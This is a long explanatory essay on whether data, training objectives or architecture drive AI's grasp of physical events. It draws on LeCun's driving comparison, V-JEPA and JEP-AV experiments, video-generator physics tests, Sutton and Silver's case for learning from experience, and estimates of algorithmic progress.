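LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with millions of hours of driving data still haven't built a car that learns as fast. When he began making this comparison, he could add that there were no driverless cars on sale or for hire that could go anywhere. That part of the argument is now weaker, because Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave 15 million rides in 2025 in cars with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 127 million miles this way up to September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

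A teenager with 20 hours of practice is far less safe than that. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Teenagers also start with 17 years of experience in seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Assuming LeCun's figure for small children's daily waking hours, and somewhat longer days after that, they have been awake for nearly 90,000 hours before their first lesson.

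Even so, Waymo's cars had far more practice than the teenager. By early 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, they had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. At 25 miles an hour, the road miles alone would take 800,000 hours, which is 40,000 times as long as the teenager's lessons and about nine times as long as the teenager's whole waking life.

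Waymo's cars rely on help that a teenage driver doesn't need. Engineers map each area in detail before the service opens there, and staff can advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked intersections. Most newly licensed drivers could have worked out what to do.

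The cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so they don't have to judge depth from flat pictures, a task GPT-6 Astra fails at. Tesla relies on cameras instead. Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to supervise.

Language pretraining can help even with driving. In 2024 Waymo's researchers adapted Google's Gemini into an experimental model called EMMA, which took in camera images and wrote the car's future positions as ordinary text. Its planning improved by 6.7% when it described the important objects and explained its decision before giving the positions. But EMMA could process only a few frames at a time and did not use lidar or radar, so it was far from ready to replace the system in Waymo's cars.

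LeCun is right that machines learn to drive much less efficiently than people do. But this doesn't support the bandwidth argument, because a car with a dozen cameras, radar and lidar takes in far more data per second than a teenager's eyes send to the brain.

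## How researchers weigh data against architecture

Driverless cars take in more data than teenagers but learn to drive more slowly. Video models present a similar puzzle, since video holds vastly more raw data than text, yet no video model reasons nearly as well as a language model. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, tried to explain why in a June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*.

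In passages that latentnumber (2025) quotes in an online discussion of the essay, Levine suggests that language models gain abilities like those of the human mind by copying what people have already understood about the world and recorded in writing. Levine calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". If this explanation is right, the models' success with a simple learning method may not mean that the mind learns in a similar way. A video model has no such written record to copy, so it has to work out for itself how objects and people behave.

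Some evidence supports the idea that text helps models because it records thinking. If so, training on text full of reasoning should help even with questions about pictures, and Han and colleagues found that it did. Language models should also do badly at tasks people think through without writing down the steps, and they are weak at one such task, mentally rotating a shape.

Other evidence fits the copying explanation less well. AI has helped to prove theorems that nobody had proved before, which a system that only copied human reasoning shouldn't be able to do. Those systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, so copying may explain their initial abilities better than the ones they developed later. Video also records the results of human thought. For example, a film of someone cooking shows what the cook decided to do at each step.

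The comparison behind the puzzle is also unfair to video. The largest network in V-JEPA 2 has about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that developers have made much less use of video than of text, though video captures physical information that is hard to put into words. More importantly, video models and language models usually differ in their training objective as well as their data. To find out which matters more, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

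### Predicting pixels

The most direct way to learn from video is to hide part of a clip and train a network to fill it in. If the network predicts the brightness of each hidden pixel, the loss can be:

loss = average of (predicted brightness − actual brightness)²

Suppose a ball rolls behind a box and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. A pixel on the left will be white (1) if the ball is there and black (0) if it isn't. If the network predicts white, its penalty is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, or 0.5 on average. If it predicts gray (0.5), its penalty is always 0.25. The network therefore does best by drawing a gray smear on both sides of the box, though the ball can never look like that.

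LeCun used this kind of uncertainty to argue against pixel prediction at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in September 2026. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report of the speech, gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frames depend on whether someone walks in or the light changes, which can't be predicted from the present frame.

Modern video generators avoid the smear. They start from random noise, so they can show the ball on the left in one attempt and on the right in the next. A language model handles uncertainty similarly, by assigning probabilities to several possible words. LeCun's argument therefore doesn't prove pixel prediction impossible, but his older complaint that it wastes effort on irrelevant detail still applies to these generators.

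### Predicting a summary

Joint-embedding prediction doesn't draw anything. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, explain how it works in V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The training program hides large blocks of a clip. A network called the encoder, f, turns the visible part x into lists of numbers. Another network, the predictor p, uses them to guess the lists for the hidden part y. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, f̄, sees the whole clip and supplies the correct lists:

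loss = ‖p(f(x)) − f̄(y)‖₁

The bars mean that the program subtracts one set of numbers from the other and adds up the sizes of the differences. Because the targets come from a copy of the encoder, the encoder can learn to leave out unpredictable details. In the box example, the lists might record that a ball will come out but not the pattern of the carpet.

This freedom also allows a cheat. If the encoder produced the same list for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the program never adjusts f̄ to reduce the loss. It only moves the weights of f̄ a little toward those of f after each step:

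new f̄ = α × old f̄ + (1 − α) × f

If α is 0.999, f̄ moves a thousandth of the way each time. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), the newer LeJEPA and LeWorldModel replace this precaution with controls on how the lists are distributed, so that the lists can't all be the same. Causal-JEPA hides whole objects instead of arbitrary blocks, which should push the model to learn how objects affect one another.

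### The same videos with a different objective

The cleanest comparison of the two objectives comes from the 2024 paper that introduced V-JEPA, by Adrien Bardes and colleagues. They trained two copies of one network on the same 2 million videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict the encoder's lists. Then they froze each network and trained a small classifier on its output:

| Test | Predicting pixels | Predicting lists |
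|---|---|---|
| Naming the activity in a video | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Recognizing fine movements | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 73.3% | 74.8% |

The list-predicting network did better on all three tests, but it was only 0.2 points ahead on movement, which matters most for judging what a falling plate will do. Its 5-point lead on naming activities also shrank to 0.2 when the researchers trained the whole network further on that task. Pixel prediction had apparently taught the network much of the same information, but in a form that was harder to use. The training objective clearly matters, but its effect in this experiment was too small to explain why video models reason so much worse than language models.

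Changes within joint-embedding prediction can have larger effects. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduced JEP-AV, a Meta model that learns from video with its sound. JEP-AV predicts how strongly each piece of a clip belongs to each of a set of learned categories, instead of matching the target numbers exactly. In one pair of runs on the same clips, both models predicted sound from sight and sight from sound, half a second at a time. Switching to categories raised the score for recognizing events from 34.2 to 42.2. With silent video, JEP-AV scored up to 2.3 points higher at recognizing movement than versions of V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, trained on the same data.

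The researchers also compared two ways of planning a route in a simulated house. Both used the same frozen encoder and learned from the same videos. One generated the encoder's future output by removing noise, while the other predicted it directly. When the goal was a sound over 9 seconds' walk away, the direct predictor succeeded 18.0% of the time and the generator 5.0%. The best systems of each kind did about equally well when the goal was 2 seconds away. The training objective may therefore matter more as a plan gets longer and small errors accumulate, though the two systems also differed in design.

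### Impossible events and V-JEPA

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, without any training for the task, on pairs of videos in which one video shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA receives the first frames, predicts the encoder's lists for the next ones and compares them with what the encoder produces when those frames arrive. The size of the error measures surprise, and the video with the larger error counts as the impossible one.

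V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did the multimodal language models Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But VideoMAEv2 had also trained on different videos from V-JEPA, so unlike the earlier comparison by Bardes and colleagues, this one doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The language models took a different test, since they had to say in words which video was impossible.

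The 98% now looks too high. Villar-Corrales and colleagues rebuilt IntPhys to remove a shortcut created by how the original videos were rendered. On the new version, the best models they tried, including V-JEPA 2, scored about 71%. That is still well above chance, but it makes the original V-JEPA's apparent match with human viewers much less impressive.

V-JEPA's results also depended on the kind of event. It was good at noticing when objects vanished or changed shape. On GRASP, it correctly judged 98% of the time whether an object had enough support, compared with 58% for untrained networks. That is promising for the stack of plates. But V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether one solid object can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues mainly blame the low frame rate. The model also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

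The amount of video mattered surprisingly little. Garrido and colleagues trained one version of their model on 128 hours of tutorial videos, less than 1% of the time the four-year-old in LeCun's argument has been awake, and it scored over 70% on every object property they tested. However, training repeated those videos about 2,000 times, because the researchers kept the total amount of training the same.

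The kind of video mattered much more. A version trained only on short clips of hand movements scored close to chance. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) lists that collection at 168 hours, more than the 128 hours of tutorials that worked well. Tutorials show whole rooms and objects that stay in view as people move around them, while the short clips mostly show a single action up close.

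More realistic video doesn't necessarily help. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, a set of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three small children. The model did not improve significantly on IntPhys 2, a harder set of impossible events. So if children learn physics from what they see, they seem to have something that V-JEPA lacks.

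JEP-AV, the newest of these models, does about as well as Gemini 4 Argon, a leading commercial model, on a test that requires combining sight and sound. On the simpler tasks, such as choosing which of two videos matches the sound of three drum strikes, JEP-AV averaged 65.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 65.3%, and people 94.8%. In a harder task, each sound stands for a way of swapping cups that hide a ball, and the model must work out where the ball ends up. People got this right 84% of the time, and no model did better than chance.

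### What video generators have learned about physics

Developers of video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are betting that a model that draws the next frame well enough will learn physics along the way. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this idea in simple simulated worlds with known physical laws. They trained generators on videos of moving and colliding shapes, then tested them on combinations of objects missing from the training videos. When the training covered 60 combinations instead of 6, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10%.

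The video generators failed when objects moved at speeds outside the training range, and larger models and more data didn't fix this. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator given a blue ball turned it into a blue square, apparently matching by color rather than shape. This resembles the shortcuts that language models learned from taxi routes. More varied video would cover more cases, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the generators the physical law behind them.

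Tests against real video have had similar results. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed events such as a falling object or a spreading liquid twice each, showed video generators the beginning, and compared their continuations with what really happened. A score of 100% would mean a continuation matched the real video as closely as the two real takes matched each other. The best generator scored about 30%. Sora scored 10%, though its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Realistic-looking video is therefore poor evidence that a generator has learned physics.

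Newer generators can do more than imitate appearances. In September 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Veo 3 could solve small mazes by generating a video of an object moving through them, without any training on mazes. Given ten attempts, it solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released less than a year before. Given such fast improvement, the failures of 2024 may not be permanent.

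Robotics companies are also starting to build on video generators. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes controllers that start from a pretrained video model, which has already learned how scenes change. It argues that controllers built on language models have stalled because they still have to learn from robot data how words and pixels relate to movements. It says only that the remaining gap "may be smaller" with video. NVIDIA sells video models and the chips that train them.

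A direct test on robots favored LeCun's method. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 and NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos on recordings from the same robot dataset, then used each model to plan a robot arm's movements. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement and moved a cup in 80% of attempts. Cosmos took four minutes and never succeeded. V-JEPA 2 was faster because it doesn't have to generate images of each possible outcome. However, the two models had been trained on different videos before the robot recordings, so their objectives may not explain the whole gap.

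LeCun wants developers to change both the data and the objective. At ECCV, he told researchers to stop working on generative models and language models and to train joint-embedding models on video, sensor readings and interaction. The planning results are his best evidence, but the 0.2-point gap in recognizing movement and the poor scores on IntPhys 2 suggest that changing both may not be enough.

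### Learning by acting

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, think AI systems need to learn from their own actions. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that these systems will soon learn mostly by trying things and observing the results. Their examples include AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through practice. On this view, even a million hours of other people's videos has the same flaw as their writing, because the learner never finds out what its own actions would have done.

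A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein comes close to isolating the effect of action. They put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements pulled a small basket carrying the other. Both kittens saw nearly the same things and spent the rest of their time in the dark. The kittens that walked learned to avoid an apparent drop, while those that rode did not. The riders recovered after two days of moving about freely. They may have been able to see depth all along without knowing how to use it to guide their paws, so the experiment is stronger evidence that action matters for skill than that it matters for knowledge.

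LeCun objects that babies learn a good deal before they can do much. In the ECCV speech, he pointed out that within their first few months, when they can barely hold anything, babies begin to grasp that hidden objects still exist. They take about nine months to understand that unsupported objects fall. V-JEPA partly follows this order. It learned from watching alone that hidden objects persist but struggled with collisions, and Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

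Villar-Corrales and colleagues' results in simulated houses give Sutton and Silver some support. When the goal was in another room, the best system, which had practiced in the simulator by trial and error, reached about a quarter of the goals, while the models that had learned mainly from video reached under 2%. But for goals two seconds away, the largest of the new video-trained models reached 92% and the system that had practiced reached 73%. The video-trained models mostly failed on long trips because they couldn't identify which moves brought them closer. With a perfect measure of distance to the goal, the same planning program would have reached 46.5% of goals 5 to 10 meters away.

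Practice, in the form of reinforcement learning, has also improved language models without any new kind of data. 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical pretraining losses. But o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on an index combining many benchmarks, while GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137. These benchmarks consist largely of problems that a computer can grade, so the result is better evidence for the value of practice in general than for its value in learning physical skills.

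### What the genome can hold

Tenenbaum and Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might guide the design of safe AI, both think that current models lack something a human brain has from birth. Tenenbaum thinks it is a basic model of objects, space and other people. He has compared the mind's grasp of physics to the program in a video game that calculates how things move. Byrnes emphasizes the learning algorithm instead. He thinks that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns within a lifetime, while the rest supplies drives and reactions that steer what it learns.

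The genome sets a limit on how much knowledge can be innate. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so each takes 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Researchers often put the size of the human genome at roughly 700 megabytes. That is a generous limit on how much it can specify about the brain, since it also has to specify the rest of the body and much of it has no known function. LeCun's 90 terabytes of text is about 120,000 times as large as the genome, and a language model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each is about 2,700 times as large.

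This weakens Amodei's suggestion that pretraining replaces part of evolution, at least if he means that evolution supplied a comparable store of knowledge. Babies are not born with encyclopedic knowledge. But evolution could still have used an enormous amount of trial and error to find a compact learning method, and pretraining might be an inefficient way to make up for the lack of one.

The limit is much less of a problem for Tenenbaum's proposal, because the core of a game's physics program fits into a few megabytes and the genome has plenty of room for something similar. But nobody knows how genes would build such a program into a brain. Byrnes's proposal needs even less space, but it relies on a learning algorithm that nobody has yet described in enough detail to build.

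Garrido and colleagues treat V-JEPA as evidence against innate knowledge, because it learned that objects persist without a built-in concept of an object. This is a reasonable response to the claim that such knowledge has to be innate, but it is weaker evidence about how babies learn, because babies don't watch the same 128 hours of video 2,000 times, as the model did.

### The case for the dataset

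Other researchers think architecture matters much less than people assume. James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that models trained for long enough on the same dataset end up behaving almost identically, whatever their design. On this view, chatbots differ mostly because they were trained on different data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on many combinations of the two and tested them on 10 fairly easy sets of questions. Models trained on the newest text needed one-twelfth as much computing power to reach the same score as models trained on the oldest. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent,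 so better text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. The later collections drew on far more of the web and used programs trained to select the pages that improve a model most. These gains therefore came from choosing better text, without adding pictures, video or other kinds of data.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Their models were tiny, and small models benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste on poor data. Many design improvements also exist to make very large training runs possible. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves only 10% of the computing power in a small run but 75% in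 a run 100,000 times larger. An experiment on small models would miss most of that benefit.

Video models provide some support for the dataset camp. When Assran and colleagues trained a model on a filtered selection of YouTube videos, it scored 1.4 points higher on average than a similar model trained on the unfiltered collection. V-JEPA's success with tutorials and failure with hand movements is stronger evidence, since only the videos changed. But the training objective also has an effect when the videos stay the same. Betker's claim seems too strong if it means the way a model learns makes no difference.

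### What counts as algorithmic progress

People who favor better methods over more data often cite the rapid pace of algorithmic progress. The most prominent recent example is Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心 reports his view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in models' capabilities over the past few years. Kaplan is comparing algorithms with computing power, though his statement is easy to misread as a claim about data. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

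Early measurements separated the effects of data and architecture. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, studied programs that label the pictures in ImageNet. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44. Everyone used the same pictures, so better data can't explain the improvement.

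Language models have no such fixed dataset. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, C, and related it to the computing power F used in training:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k describes how much extra computing power helps, and b is everything else that makes a model better. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes from the same family. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

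e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. It also can't separate algorithms from data. If a company keeps its model design the same but removes spam from its training text, and the new model scores higher for the same computing power, b rises and the formula counts the improvement as algorithmic. Ho and colleagues state that the "training recipe" they measure includes both algorithms and data.

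Patel and Han's results suggest that the data's share could be large. In their experiment, better text accounted for about two thirds of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applied to the sixfold yearly gain, better data would contribute a factor of about 3.2 and better models a factor of about 1.9. These figures are only illustrative, because Patel and Han studied small models before any reinforcement learning. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post, gives a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, but it defines algorithms more narrowly and counts spending on data separately.

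Pretraining loss doesn't separate the effects of data and architecture. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Better text, better model designs and more computing power could all have contributed. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so the trend doesn't show whether the models understand physical events any better.

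Companies also use computing power to produce data, by generating training text and letting models practice, which is partly why Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. When a model improves after training on its own successful attempts, the algorithm, the computing power and the new data all contribute, so any division of credit among them is partly a matter of convention.

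### If the same model had ten times more video

The positions are easier to tell apart when their supporters have to predict the result of an experiment. Assran and colleagues came close to running such an experiment when they increased V-JEPA's training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, which raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1.0 point. Increasing the network from 300 million to a billion parameters added another 1.5 points. But recognizing what a video shows is much easier than reasoning about it, so the small gain doesn't show which position is right.

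The table shows what each position implies for a multimodal model that keeps its present design and objective but trains on ten times more video. None of these researchers has published a forecast for exactly this case, so the predictions are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Expected result of ten times more video | What should help more |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | Better perception of movement, but little improvement in reasoning | Records of human thinking, or a way to learn what people learn from experience |
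| LeCun | Little improvement while the model predicts pixels or tokens | The same video with joint-embedding prediction |
| Developers of video generators | Steady improvement in physics as the generated video becomes more accurate | Larger generators along with the extra video |
| Sutton and Silver | Some improvement in recognizing events, but little in choosing actions | Practice with real consequences |
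| Tenenbaum | Slow improvement, with mistakes in unfamiliar situations | Built-in models of objects, space and people |
| Byrnes | Some improvement, but still far less learned per hour than a child learns | A learning algorithm closer to the brain's |
| Betker | A large improvement if the new video shows new kinds of events, and little if it repeats the old ones | Better selection of video |
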